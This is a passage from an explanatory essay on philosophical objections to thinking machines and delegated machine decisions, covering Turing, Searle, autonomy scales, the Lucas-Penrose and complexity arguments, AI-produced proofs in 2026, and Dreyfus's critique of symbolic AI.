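# Philosophical objections to thinking machines and machine decision-making, and whether they can stop the development of autonomous agents

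## Thinking machines, autonomous agents and delegated decisions

The philosophy of artificial intelligence concerns whether a machine could think, understand or have a mind, and what people should let machines do. Much of it consists of objections. A possibility objection is an argument that machines cannot think, understand or decide as people do. A desirability objection is an argument that people should not give machines certain decisions, however well the machines might make them. Some writers reply to both that the debate will make little difference, because autonomous software and androids (now usually called humanoid robots) will arrive whichever side wins. These writers include founders of machine ethics, a field whose researchers try to build moral decision-making into machines.

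The example of a blocked credit card in *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) is enough to separate these issues. Colin Allen, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, drove from Texas to California and did not try to use a particular card until he was near the Pacific. The pump at a filling station rejected it. At a second station, a message told him to take the card to the cashier, but he called the card company instead. Its central computer had found a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no trail of spending leading there, and automatically flagged his account. A human agent listened to his story and removed the flag.

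One objection is that machines don't decide as people do. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a computer compared a fuel purchase with a pattern, while an agent on the phone heard an explanation and believed it, and one can doubt that these are the same sort of act. Whether people should let a machine decide is a separate question. Allen and colleagues admit that little depends on a tank of fuel, but they ask how we would feel if an automated medical system denied someone we love a life-saving operation. They had no doubt that people would build such machines whatever the answers to these questions, writing that autonomous systems "are coming whether we like it or not".

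The answer to one of these questions need not settle the others. Someone may think that the card computer understands nothing and still want it to watch for thieves. Someone else may believe that a machine has a mind but refuse to give it any say over surgical operations, much as hospitals refuse most people. The forecast about development is a claim about what engineers, buyers and legislatures will do, but it depends partly on the philosophy. Fewer people would buy the machines if a possibility objection showed that they would decide badly, and a parliament might ban them if a desirability objection persuaded it. Anyone who predicts that development will continue regardless must therefore hold either that the objections fail or that they will not lead the people who could stop it to do so.

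### Turing's game and his list of objections

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought "Can machines think?" too vague to argue about. If ordinary usage fixed the meaning of the words, he wrote, an opinion poll would settle the answer, which is absurd. He replaced the question with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who must work out from typed answers which is which. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before.

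Turing wanted typed answers to hide the players' looks and voices because he was testing intellectual capacities, not physical ones. He allowed only digital computers into the game, and asked whether any imaginable computer could do well, not whether those of his day could. He also saw that the game might be unfair to the machine, which could do something that deserves to be called thinking but lose because it differed so much from a man. A loss would therefore prove little, though a win would still count in the machine's favor.

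Turing also made a forecast, which *Who are you?* (2026) rightly separates from his criterion. He believed that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,023 games, each up to five minutes long, in which the interrogator typed to a person and a program at the same time. One program was GPT-4.5, a large language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more). When it was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators took it for the human in 73 per cent of games, so they were right in only 27 per cent. Without the persona they were right in 64 per cent, still below Turing's 70 per cent. Against ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, they were right in 77 per cent,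 only seven points above Turing's figure, so his forecast did not set a very high bar.

Turing's criterion is harder to meet. Jones and Bergen compared their programs with chance, whereas Turing had asked for a comparison with the game played by a man and a woman. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) included that game and set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. The model was the older GPT-4, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the extra time. In 61 per cent of Jones and Bergen's games the interrogator made small talk, which is narrower than the examination Turing had in mind. Machines can now pass for people in a short chat, but whether that bears on thinking depends on accepting Turing's substitution of the game for the question of whether machines can think, and many of his opponents do not accept it.

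He listed nine objections himself, and answered each. In his order they are:

1. The theological objection: thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which machines lack.
2. The "heads in the sand" objection: thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope and believe that there can be none.
3. The mathematical objection: theorems of logic, Gödel's best known among them, set limits to what such machines can do.
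4. The argument from consciousness: a machine that writes a sonnet does not equal a brain unless it writes from thoughts and emotions that it feels.
5. Arguments from various disabilities: a machine will never do X, where X may be telling right from wrong, falling in love or enjoying strawberries and cream.
6. Lady Lovelace's objection: a machine originates nothing and does only what people know how to order it to do.
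7. The argument from continuity in the nervous system: nerves do not work in discrete steps, so a machine that does cannot mimic them.
8. The argument from informality of behaviour: no set of rules covers what a person should do in every circumstance, so people are not machines.
9. The argument from extrasensory perception: telepathy, for which Turing thought the evidence overwhelming, would let a human player beat the machine.

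All nine objections concern whether a thinking machine is possible. Even the "heads in the sand" objection expresses dread of thinking machines and the hope that they are impossible, rather than a call to ban them. None of the nine is that a machine should not make decisions even if it could make them well.

### Strong AI, weak AI and human-level AI

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) distinguished strong AI from weak AI. Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands, and that its program explains how people understand. Weak AI is the claim that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind, useful for stating and testing hypotheses precisely. Later writers widened weak AI to include the claim that computers can act as if they were intelligent. Searle objected only to strong AI. He argued against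 it with the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who gives perfect answers in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the answers.

Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that performs as well as people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing systems on ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and comparing their scores with those of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The tests deliberately measure only what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. It is still unsettled which people AI must match. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as the standard, and a system could outperform the median person in Burnell and colleagues' sample without meeting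 that standard.

One of Searle's examples shows how much the three ideas differ. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written a program that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, the program could print the expected "no", although this isn't stated in the story. In Searle's view, only weak AI is true of this program. It helps psychologists test ideas about how people follow stories, but it has no mind and falls far short of people's general abilities.

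Suppose instead that Searle is wrong and the program really does grasp that the man went hungry, but that a fault garbles everything it prints. Now it has a mind, as strong AI asserts, though it does not act intelligently, is no use as a research tool and matches people at nothing. Or suppose that engineers extend the program until it equals people at every intellectual task, by methods quite unlike human thought. That would be human-level AI. If Searle is right it would still have no mind, and a psychologist might learn very little about people from it. (It would of course act as if it were intelligent, so in the wider sense of the term weak AI comes along with human-level AI. The reverse does not hold.)

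Writers often confuse these terms. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions, one of which defines a strong AI system as "an entirely autonomous computer system" outside all human control. That definition has nothing to do with Searle's question. The confusion matters because even a successful argument against strong AI in Searle's sense leaves open how well machines will perform, and therefore whether anyone will want them. Allen and colleagues relied on this distinction. They disagreed among themselves about strong AI but held that engineers could work on making autonomous systems behave acceptably whoever was right.

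In *Yesterday's tomorrow today*, the economist Jamie Morgan (2018) finds that weak AI has come to stand for a concern with what machines do, and strong AI for a concern with what kind of thing they are. He grants that few researchers are outright technological determinists, but he thinks that looking only at function inclines people towards the view that AI is coming and society must cope. If he is right, the forecast about development depends partly on the choice of definition.

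### Degrees of autonomy

An autonomous agent is a software system or robot that is given a goal and then chooses and carries out the steps towards it without a person approving each one. "Autonomous" here implies nothing about free will. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, doubt that today's agents have agency in the philosophical sense, because nobody knows them to have beliefs or desires. They grade systems by how much control has passed from people to the model, the component that learned its behaviour from data.

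| Level | What the model does | What people control | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on the program's flow | Everything | Nothing |
| Router | Picks which branch of the program runs | How each function works | When it runs |
| Tool call | Picks a function and the inputs to it | What functions the program performs | How it performs them |
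| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue, and with what step | What functions exist | Which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing, once the request is in | Everything |

The card company's computer would handle the odd purchase differently at each level. A simple processor would write a note about it for a clerk to read. A router would send the account down a "block" or "allow" path, which is roughly what happened to Allen. With tool calls, the system might choose between blocking the card, lowering its limit and texting the owner, and fill in the amount or the message. A multi-step agent could text the owner, check the reply against recent bookings, and continue until it treated the matter as closed. A fully autonomous agent could write fraud tests that no one at the company had thought of and run them on every account. Mitchell and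 colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as they give up more control.

The machine in the real case ranks low on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, yet it stopped a man from buying fuel. The scale measures how much of a program's course the model controls, not how much power the program has over people. A router that sorted patients into "operate" and "do not operate" would have a great deal of authority despite having very little autonomy.

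Other scales are based on the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after that role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises them as running from operator, who directs every action, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who can only monitor. The two scales can rate the same product differently. Devin, a software-engineering agent, writes and runs code, so the wording of the table puts it in the bottom row. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* places it at approver, one step short of full autonomy, because it turns to the user when it fails or reaches a risky point. However, Mitchell and colleagues add that a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", and whether a given product does so depends on the constraints its owner has set.

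### Advising, deciding and complex decisions

A machine advises when it informs a person who decides, and it decides when its output takes effect unless somebody steps in. Delegation means giving a machine the authority to decide. By this test, the card computer made the decision, and the agent on the phone reviewed it afterwards.

In practice, the line between advising and deciding can blur, as a German case shows. SCHUFA, a private company, computes scores that predict whether people will repay a loan, and lenders use the scores when they grant or refuse credit. Formally, SCHUFA only advises. European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, but it was unclear whether a score counted as a decision (Verfassungsblog, 2023). In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does, to the extent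 that lenders give it "a determining role" (SCL, *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies are contrary to GDPR*). The German court that referred the case had said that lenders relied strongly on the scores.

On this reasoning, how people use the machine's output matters more than what it is called. A loan officer who overrules one score in five is taking advice, while one who never overrules any has probably delegated the decision. It is hard to tell from outside, though, because she may have checked every file and happened to agree.

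People can also delegate decisions without fully intending to. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as a transfer of authority to carry out tasks, and notes that vague instructions leave agents more discretion. For example, someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight leaves it to decide how to weigh price against departure time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also includes responsibility and accountability in what the delegator transfers. Defining delegation as a transfer of authority alone is safer, because philosophers dispute whether a machine can bear responsibility.

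Most objectors worry about complex decisions, not simple ones like a thermostat's. A complex decision weighs several values or uncertain facts, and no agreed procedure gives the answer. A calculation with a million steps is not complex in this sense if it has one answer that anyone can check. Management textbooks draw a similar distinction. LibreTexts' *Programmed and Nonprogrammed Decisions* contrasts routine choices, whose rules one person can teach another, with novel ones, whose criteria are not well defined. Tomašev and colleagues use "complexity" to mean difficulty, but they separately list the features that matter here: how uncertain the situation is, how far success is a matter of preference, and how much effort it takes to verify the result.

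They also list reversibility, which has more to do with the stakes than with complexity. The decision about Allen's card depended on one uncertain fact, whether the man at the pump was its owner, and a phone call fixed the problem. A hospital deciding whether to refuse an operation may have to weigh a patient's chance of survival against the pain of treatment and the needs of the next person waiting. Competent doctors can disagree about that, and an appeal may come too late.

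## Arguments from mathematics that machines cannot match human minds

Several writers believe they have proved that no machine can match a human mind, or something close to it. Some argue from a theorem in logic, some from the behaviour of complex systems, and others from the theory of how long computers take to solve problems. A sound proof would leave a hospital little reason to hand decisions to a machine. It would also be stronger evidence than any number of failed experiments, because better engineering could not overturn it. But each of these arguments has at least one doubtful premise.

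### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, exact enough for a machine to check every step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unproved. He also showed how to construct such a statement, now called the system's Gödel sentence. It is a statement about numbers that amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". If the system proved it, a proof would exist, and because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic, the system could also prove that the proof exists, and so contradict itself. A consistent system therefore has no proof of its Gödel sentence, and since this is what the sentence states, the sentence is true.

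The Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought that this refuted the idea that a mind is a machine. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, runs as follows:

1. A machine works by definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, that system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
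3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So whatever machine anyone offers as a model of the mind, a person can do something that it cannot.
5. So no machine is a complete model of a human mind.

An engineer might add the missing sentence to the machine as a new axiom. Lucas replied that this makes a different machine, with its own Gödel sentence. Programming the machine to keep adding such sentences forever doesn't help, because the rule for adding them is itself finite and definite, and one can use it to construct another sentence that the machine cannot prove.

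The third premise is the weak point. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The system can prove that conditional too, because the reasoning behind it is ordinary arithmetic. To assert the sentence itself, a person has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Unless the person has some other way of knowing that the system is consistent, she is no better able than the machine to establish that the sentence is true.

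People have wrongly believed a system to be consistent before. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, the everyday way of reasoning about collections, which turned out to contain a contradiction. In ordinary logic a contradictory system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, which is then false. Anyone who thought they could see that naive set theory's Gödel sentence was true would have been mistaken.

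Lucas conceded that only the conditional has a formal proof. But he argued that the machine must be consistent if he is, because the mechanist offers it as a model of him, and that people may assert their own consistency on informal grounds. They withdraw contradictions when they notice them, they won't say just anything, and they have to assume they are consistent to think at all. These are good reasons to call people self-correcting, but someone who withdraws every contradiction she finds may still hold others she hasn't found.

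The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that an inconsistent machine would affirm every statement, which people do not do. That is true of a machine that derives every consequence of its axioms. A large language model sometimes contradicts itself without printing every possible sentence, because it does not derive its sentences from axioms. Its circuits follow exact rules, but its output about arithmetic is not a list of theorems, so the first two premises do not apply to it. Lucas had excluded such machines from the start by allowing a machine to choose at random only among steps that could not make it inconsistent.

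Turing had answered the mathematical objection eleven years earlier, using a theorem of his own that applies to machines directly. If a question-answering machine is given a description of another machine and asked whether that other machine will ever answer "yes" to anything, then for some descriptions it will answer wrongly or never answer. (Looking back, Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, agreed that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and fits machines more naturally, but said that Gödel's had given him "something more".) Turing replied that no one had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who outwits one machine has not beaten all machines at once, since another may be cleverer.

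Lucas thought the last remark irrelevant because he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better, and one difference is enough to show that they are not. He is right about that, but it doesn't answer Turing's short reply. Everyone else can see that the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" is true, for example, while Lucas could not assert it without contradicting himself. It hardly follows that other people had a mental power he lacked.

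Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He concluded that mathematicians do not discover what is true by following a calculation procedure that they can know is sound, meaning that it never yields a falsehood. If they knew it was sound, they would also know that its Gödel sentence was true, which the procedure could never establish. Penrose then looked for a process in the brain that no computer could carry out, and proposed a new kind of collapse of quantum states. But his conclusion rules out only procedures that mathematicians can know are sound. They may follow one that is sound but too complicated for anyone to recognise as sound, or one that sometimes yields falsehoods. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, but this addresses only the second possibility. Most specialists think that the argument fails,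 though they disagree about where.

If Lucas was right, "strong artificial intelligence" is false, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. The article uses the phrase for the claim that people could in principle build a machine with all human cognitive abilities, which is closer to human-level AI than to Searle's strong AI. Engineers would still lose very little, because Lucas accepted that machines might simulate any particular piece of mindlike behaviour and outdo people in nearly every respect. He denied only that one machine could simulate every piece. He even allowed that a sufficiently complicated construction might begin to have a mind of its own, which would give people a second way of bringing minds into the world besides having children. He wrote that it would then no longer count as a machine, but that distinction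 would not matter to a hospital deciding whether to buy one.

### Brains, hurricanes and other complex systems

The hospital would care about the claim of Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, with a second edition in 2025) they argue that no AI will ever reach human-level intelligence. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, sets out the reasoning of the first edition, which comes to this:

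1. To match human intelligence, a machine would have to cope with complex systems such as the weather or the stock market as people do, or else reproduce the human brain and nervous system, which is itself a complex system.
2. It could do either only with a model that predicts the system accurately enough for the task.
3. No one can make such a model of a fully complex system.
4. So no machine will match human intelligence.

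Simon calls a system "fully complex" if it has all seven features on Landgrebe and Smith's list. Its parts and boundaries change over time. The parts play different roles, as different proteins do in a cell, and may switch roles. All four of the basic physical forces are typically at work in it. One cannot work out its path from an average over its possible states. A steady supply of energy keeps it from settling down. The line between the system and its surroundings keeps moving. It is also chaotic, so a small difference at the start can become a large one later.

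Simon grants that even much simpler problems, such as predicting the motion of three bodies under mutual gravity, can't be solved exactly. He doubts that good enough approximations are impossible in principle, and points to two NASA missions, DART and OSIRIS-REx, as signs that people tend to find a good approximation when they badly want one. But a spacecraft's path is far easier to predict than a stock market, so these successes are weak evidence about the systems that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

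His objections to the first two premises are stronger. People cannot say where a hurricane will be at noon on Thursday, but they board up the windows, watch a forecast that comes from a computer model, and perhaps leave town. If such rough methods count as coping, a machine can cope with rough models too. Otherwise, people do not cope with hurricanes, and a machine need not do so to match them.

On reproducing the brain, Simon distinguishes between copying one particular system and building a new example of its kind. Perhaps no one can build a model that predicts to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Anyone who hopes to live on as a digital copy of herself may need the first sort of model, but an engineer who wants human-level AI needs only the second. The relevant kind is "system with human-level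 intelligence", not "system as complex as a human being".

Turing made a similar point in answer to the argument from continuity in the nervous system. He considered a differential analyser, a calculating machine that does not work in discrete steps. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what the analyser will print when asked for the value of π, but it can give the right sort of answer by choosing 3.14 with a probability of 0.55 and nearby values such as 3.13 and 3.15 less often. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

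Landgrebe and Smith could make a weaker claim, that a machine must have the seven features itself. Simon replies that some digital systems arguably do. An artificial neural network changes as it trains, gets stuck in some states and can behave almost chaotically. He also mentions Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. That example is weak, since nothing in the grid obviously corresponds to the interplay of physical forces. The bigger problem with the weaker claim is that no one has shown that intelligence comes from these features and could not come from anything else.

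Matching human performance doesn't seem to require modelling a brain. A pocket calculator adds faster than any accountant and contains no model of how accountants add. Human-level AI is a claim about what a system accomplishes, so proving that one method can't achieve it doesn't rule out the others. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need their argument about coping, which the hurricane example undermines. They are right to worry about machines that learn from past data in a changing world, but people also misjudge change, and only tests can show whether machines do so more often. Simon agrees with them about the limits of the AI systems of 2023, but he wrote at the end of his review of their book, subtitled *Artificial Intelligence Without Fear*, that he was still afraid.

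### Learning to behave like a person

In van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the target is narrower. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so that some program for it exists. They deny that anyone could find a program even roughly like it through machine learning, because the search is intractable: the time it takes grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could handle any but the smallest cases. Their argument has this form:

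1. To build humanlike AI by machine learning, an engineer must solve a problem called AI-by-Learning.
2. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would yield a fast method for another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method.
4. So AI-by-Learning has none, and no engineer will build humanlike AI this way in the foreseeable future.

To make the first premise precise, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. The data are samples from a distribution *D* of situations paired with human behaviours. Ingenia must find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves in a humanlike way slightly more often than chance would.

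Suppose that in each situation a person might show any of *h* behaviours, out of *b* that are possible. A program that picked blindly would choose a humanlike behaviour with probability *h/b*. Ingenia's program has to reach at least

*h/b* + ε(*n*),

where *n* measures how many symbols it takes to describe a situation. Ingenia need not succeed every time, only with some probability δ(*n*). Both ε and δ must be non-negligible, which means that for large *n* they stay above 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed number *d*. For example, if 4 of 16 behaviours are humanlike, chance is 25 per cent. With *n* = 100 and a required advantage of 1/*n*², a program that gets 25.01 per cent right will do. An advantage of 1/2^*n* would not count as non-negligible. At *n* = 100 it is less than one in 10^30, and no feasible number of tests would detect it.

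Perfect-vs-Chance is a computational problem with no special connection to people. The input is a set of strings of *n* ones and zeros, each labelled 0 or 1, and it is guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program beats a coin toss by more than a negligible amount (1/2^(*n*^*c*), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1). The problem is to decide which case holds. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, although the wide gap between the two cases makes it look easy. Almost all researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, but this depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

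The second premise links the two problems. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method and runs it on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and 0 and 1 as the only possible behaviours. The method returns a program, which Ingenia tests on fresh samples. Ingenia repeats this many times and keeps the program that scores best. If that program clearly beats chance, the answer is that a perfect program exists, because otherwise no short program could have done so well. If it doesn't, the answer is that no perfect program exists, because if one did, the method would almost certainly have found a good program by now. The method would therefore quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so no such method can exist.

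Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the use of the letter *D*. It stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the first premise, but in the second it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, because the method has to work on whatever samples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method might therefore learn well from human behaviour and fail on Perfect-vs-Chance without contradiction. Defining AI-by-Learning as the problem of learning from any such distribution would make the second premise true but the first false, because learning how people behave does not require the ability to learn from every such distribution. It is well known that some things are unlearnable, a point Guerzhoy traces to a 1984 paper.

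He shows the flaw by applying the same proof to another task. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test programs that recognise objects. If "recognising images in ImageNet" replaces humanlike AI in the proof, every mathematical step still holds, since the proof contains nothing about people. It would follow that no program can learn to classify these images, which programs have done since 2012. It would also follow that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

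Real data have structure that learning methods can exploit. Human chess moves, for example, mostly obey the rules of chess. Convolutional networks, the type of program that first did well on ImageNet, suit natural images because of assumptions built into their design. Guerzhoy likens drawing conclusions about human behaviour from the general problem to a mistake about logical formulas. Finding values that make a formula true is hard in general but easy when each clause has only two terms, so one cannot call a particular formula hard without looking at it.

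People can carry out algorithms, perhaps including ones that scramble their input so thoroughly that no learner could predict the result. This might make some human behaviour unlearnable, which could repair van Rooij and colleagues' proof. Guerzhoy answers that people need pen and paper to carry out such algorithms. The learning problem may become easy if the data include what people write down along the way, and it is unnatural if the data leave this out, like guessing a coded message without the key. He does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour, and he thinks a future proof might show that they can't.

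Van Rooij and Olivia Guest restated their conclusion in 2026, writing that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. In their argument, they cite the 2024 proof as established and do not answer Guerzhoy. A Radboud University news item on this work also reports a comparison with tide tables, which predicted tides long before anyone could explain them. Similarly, AI models may predict what people do without explaining how people think. This is a fair warning to psychologists, and it does not depend on the theorem.

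Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable must prove that a fast method of finding it exists and that they have that method. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability. But a forecaster who thinks human-level AI is only likely doesn't need such a proof, just as an oil company can expect to find oil without a guaranteed method.

### The mathematics that AI produced in 2026

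During these disputes, AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics, the subject in which Lucas and Penrose had located the human advantage. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's Claude models. The evening before, someone at a dinner had asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that he advised against being sure, because AI had already shown that the zeros lie no more than 3/8 from the line.

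The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several other programs checked the reasoning. This work produced a certificate, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

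Other results needed less human help. In October the AI company OpenAI had released 372 results at once, by the count in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

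The permanent is a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that computing it takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of the table's width. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had seen such a proof since the late 1970s as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP, the conjecture that the word "intractable" in van Rooij and colleagues' theorem depends on.

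None of this affects Lucas's argument, which says that for each consistent machine there is a sentence it cannot prove. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to have a proof, so he had not ruled out a machine helping to find it. The certificate even contains an example of the conditional that troubled him. Two of the checking programs come with a proof that they can never accept a false proof if set theory is sound. The mathematicians who rely on this proof trust set theory for informal reasons, much as Lucas trusted himself.

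Penrose's position is weakened more. He may still be right that the brain does something no computer can, but he inferred this from what mathematicians achieve, and computers now achieve a good deal of that. One might answer that the insight behind the Riemann proof came from Alpöge. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and argues that current AI could not have done it alone and that human-level AI has not arrived. This is a reasonable reading of the Riemann proof, but it is much harder to apply to results that came from one prompt.

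Landgrebe and Smith can accept all of these results. A stock market's behavior changes over time, but a proof that passes the checks today will still pass them next year, so mathematics is a poor test of whether machines can cope with complex systems. The results do count against the idea that a machine must reproduce a brain before it can do difficult intellectual work.

Van Rooij and colleagues' argument also has a gap that would remain even if someone repaired their proof. They write of "human-like or human-level" minds as if the two went together, and they extend their conclusion to single capacities such as reasoning and problem-solving. But their theorem is about resemblance, since Ingenia's program has to do what people do. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, read OpenAI's proof and, as Aaronson reports, found a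 bizarre recursive construction that she called "some alien craziness". Written versions of the Riemann proof, according to Torres, ran to more than 250,000 pages. No mathematician would have written either proof, and van Rooij and colleagues could fairly cite both as evidence that machines do not behave like people. But a checker accepts a valid proof whoever or whatever wrote it, so a machine can outdo people at proving theorems without resembling them.

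## Arguments that intelligence needs skill, a body and a shared world

A driver has no complete list of rules to work from, unlike a mathematician, who knows before she starts which axioms and rules a proof may use. In his answer to the argument from informality of behaviour, Turing imagined a person who stops at red lights and goes at green ones, then meets a faulty signal showing both. She may decide that stopping is safest, but stopping may lead to a further difficulty that her rules do not cover either. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every such case, but he did not accept that people are therefore not machines.

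Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", which people can know and act on, from laws of behaviour, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People may lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour in everything they do. A long search that failed to find such laws would not show that there are none. Turing had written a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one.

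People could still be machines of some sort, but an engineer cannot write a program from laws that nobody has found. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus built his case against AI on this difficulty. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, held that programs for digital computers leave out three things that people do: they stay dimly aware of what lies at the edge of their attention, they tell the essential from the accidental, and they tolerate ambiguity. He expected no significant progress on tasks that need these abilities until someone built a completely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the brain.

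### Four assumptions behind early AI

Most early researchers wrote programs that handled symbols according to explicit rules, an approach now known as symbolic AI. One of its successes was STUDENT, a 1964 program that solved algebra problems stated in English. It looked for words such as "times" and "equals", so it would read "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Dreyfus wondered why anyone expected such programs to grow into general intelligence. He found four assumptions behind this expectation, and he thought researchers treated them as axioms when each was a hypothesis that might be false.

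The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with nerve cells as on/off switches, since a nerve cell either fires or does not. Dreyfus answered that a device is digital only if each pulse stands for a definite symbol or step. If the rate of pulses carries the information, as the computer pioneer John von Neumann had suggested, the brain is more like a slide rule, on which every point along a continuous scale represents a value.

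The psychological assumption is that the mind applies formal rules to pieces of information, whatever the brain is like. Dreyfus thought this sounded obvious only because "information" has two senses. People certainly take in information in the everyday sense, in which it means something. In the mathematical theory that engineers use, a bit only identifies which of two equally likely signals was sent, so a page of nonsense may hold as many bits as a page of sense. The fact that people take in meaningful information is therefore no evidence that their minds compute with bits.

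An engineer could give up both assumptions and still hope to write an intelligent program. She would need only the epistemological assumption, that formal rules that don't depend on context can express everything people know. As the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in The New York Review of Books in 1973, planets do not solve the equations that describe how they move. A theory might likewise describe intelligent behaviour even if nobody's mind contained it.

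Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, considers the attack on this assumption the most important part of Dreyfus's case and illustrates it with the word "hot". A computer might have one rule that "hot" means high in temperature and another that it means peppery. To choose between them, it needs a third rule, perhaps that "hot" means peppery if the text has mentioned a spicy dish. But a text about Mexican food may also call a dish hot because it has just left the oven. The third rule therefore needs another rule to cover its exceptions, that rule will have exceptions too, and there seems to be no end to this.

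The ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts that a programmer could list one by one. Brey describes a shopper who has locked her keys in the car. Her goal is unclear, since she may want the keys, the car, or just the quickest way home. It is also unclear which facts are relevant. A wire hanger lying in the street matters only once she thinks of breaking in, and the car's previous owner matters only if he might have kept a spare key. Dreyfus held that people's needs and activities determine which facts they notice at all, and that people do not first collect neutral facts and then work out which are important.

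### From novice to expert

For years Dreyfus suspected that nobody could write common sense down as rules, but he had no good argument against people who thought somebody eventually would. His brother Stuart, an engineer, gave him one by describing the stages in which people acquire skills. Dreyfus (1992) illustrates these stages with chess in *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

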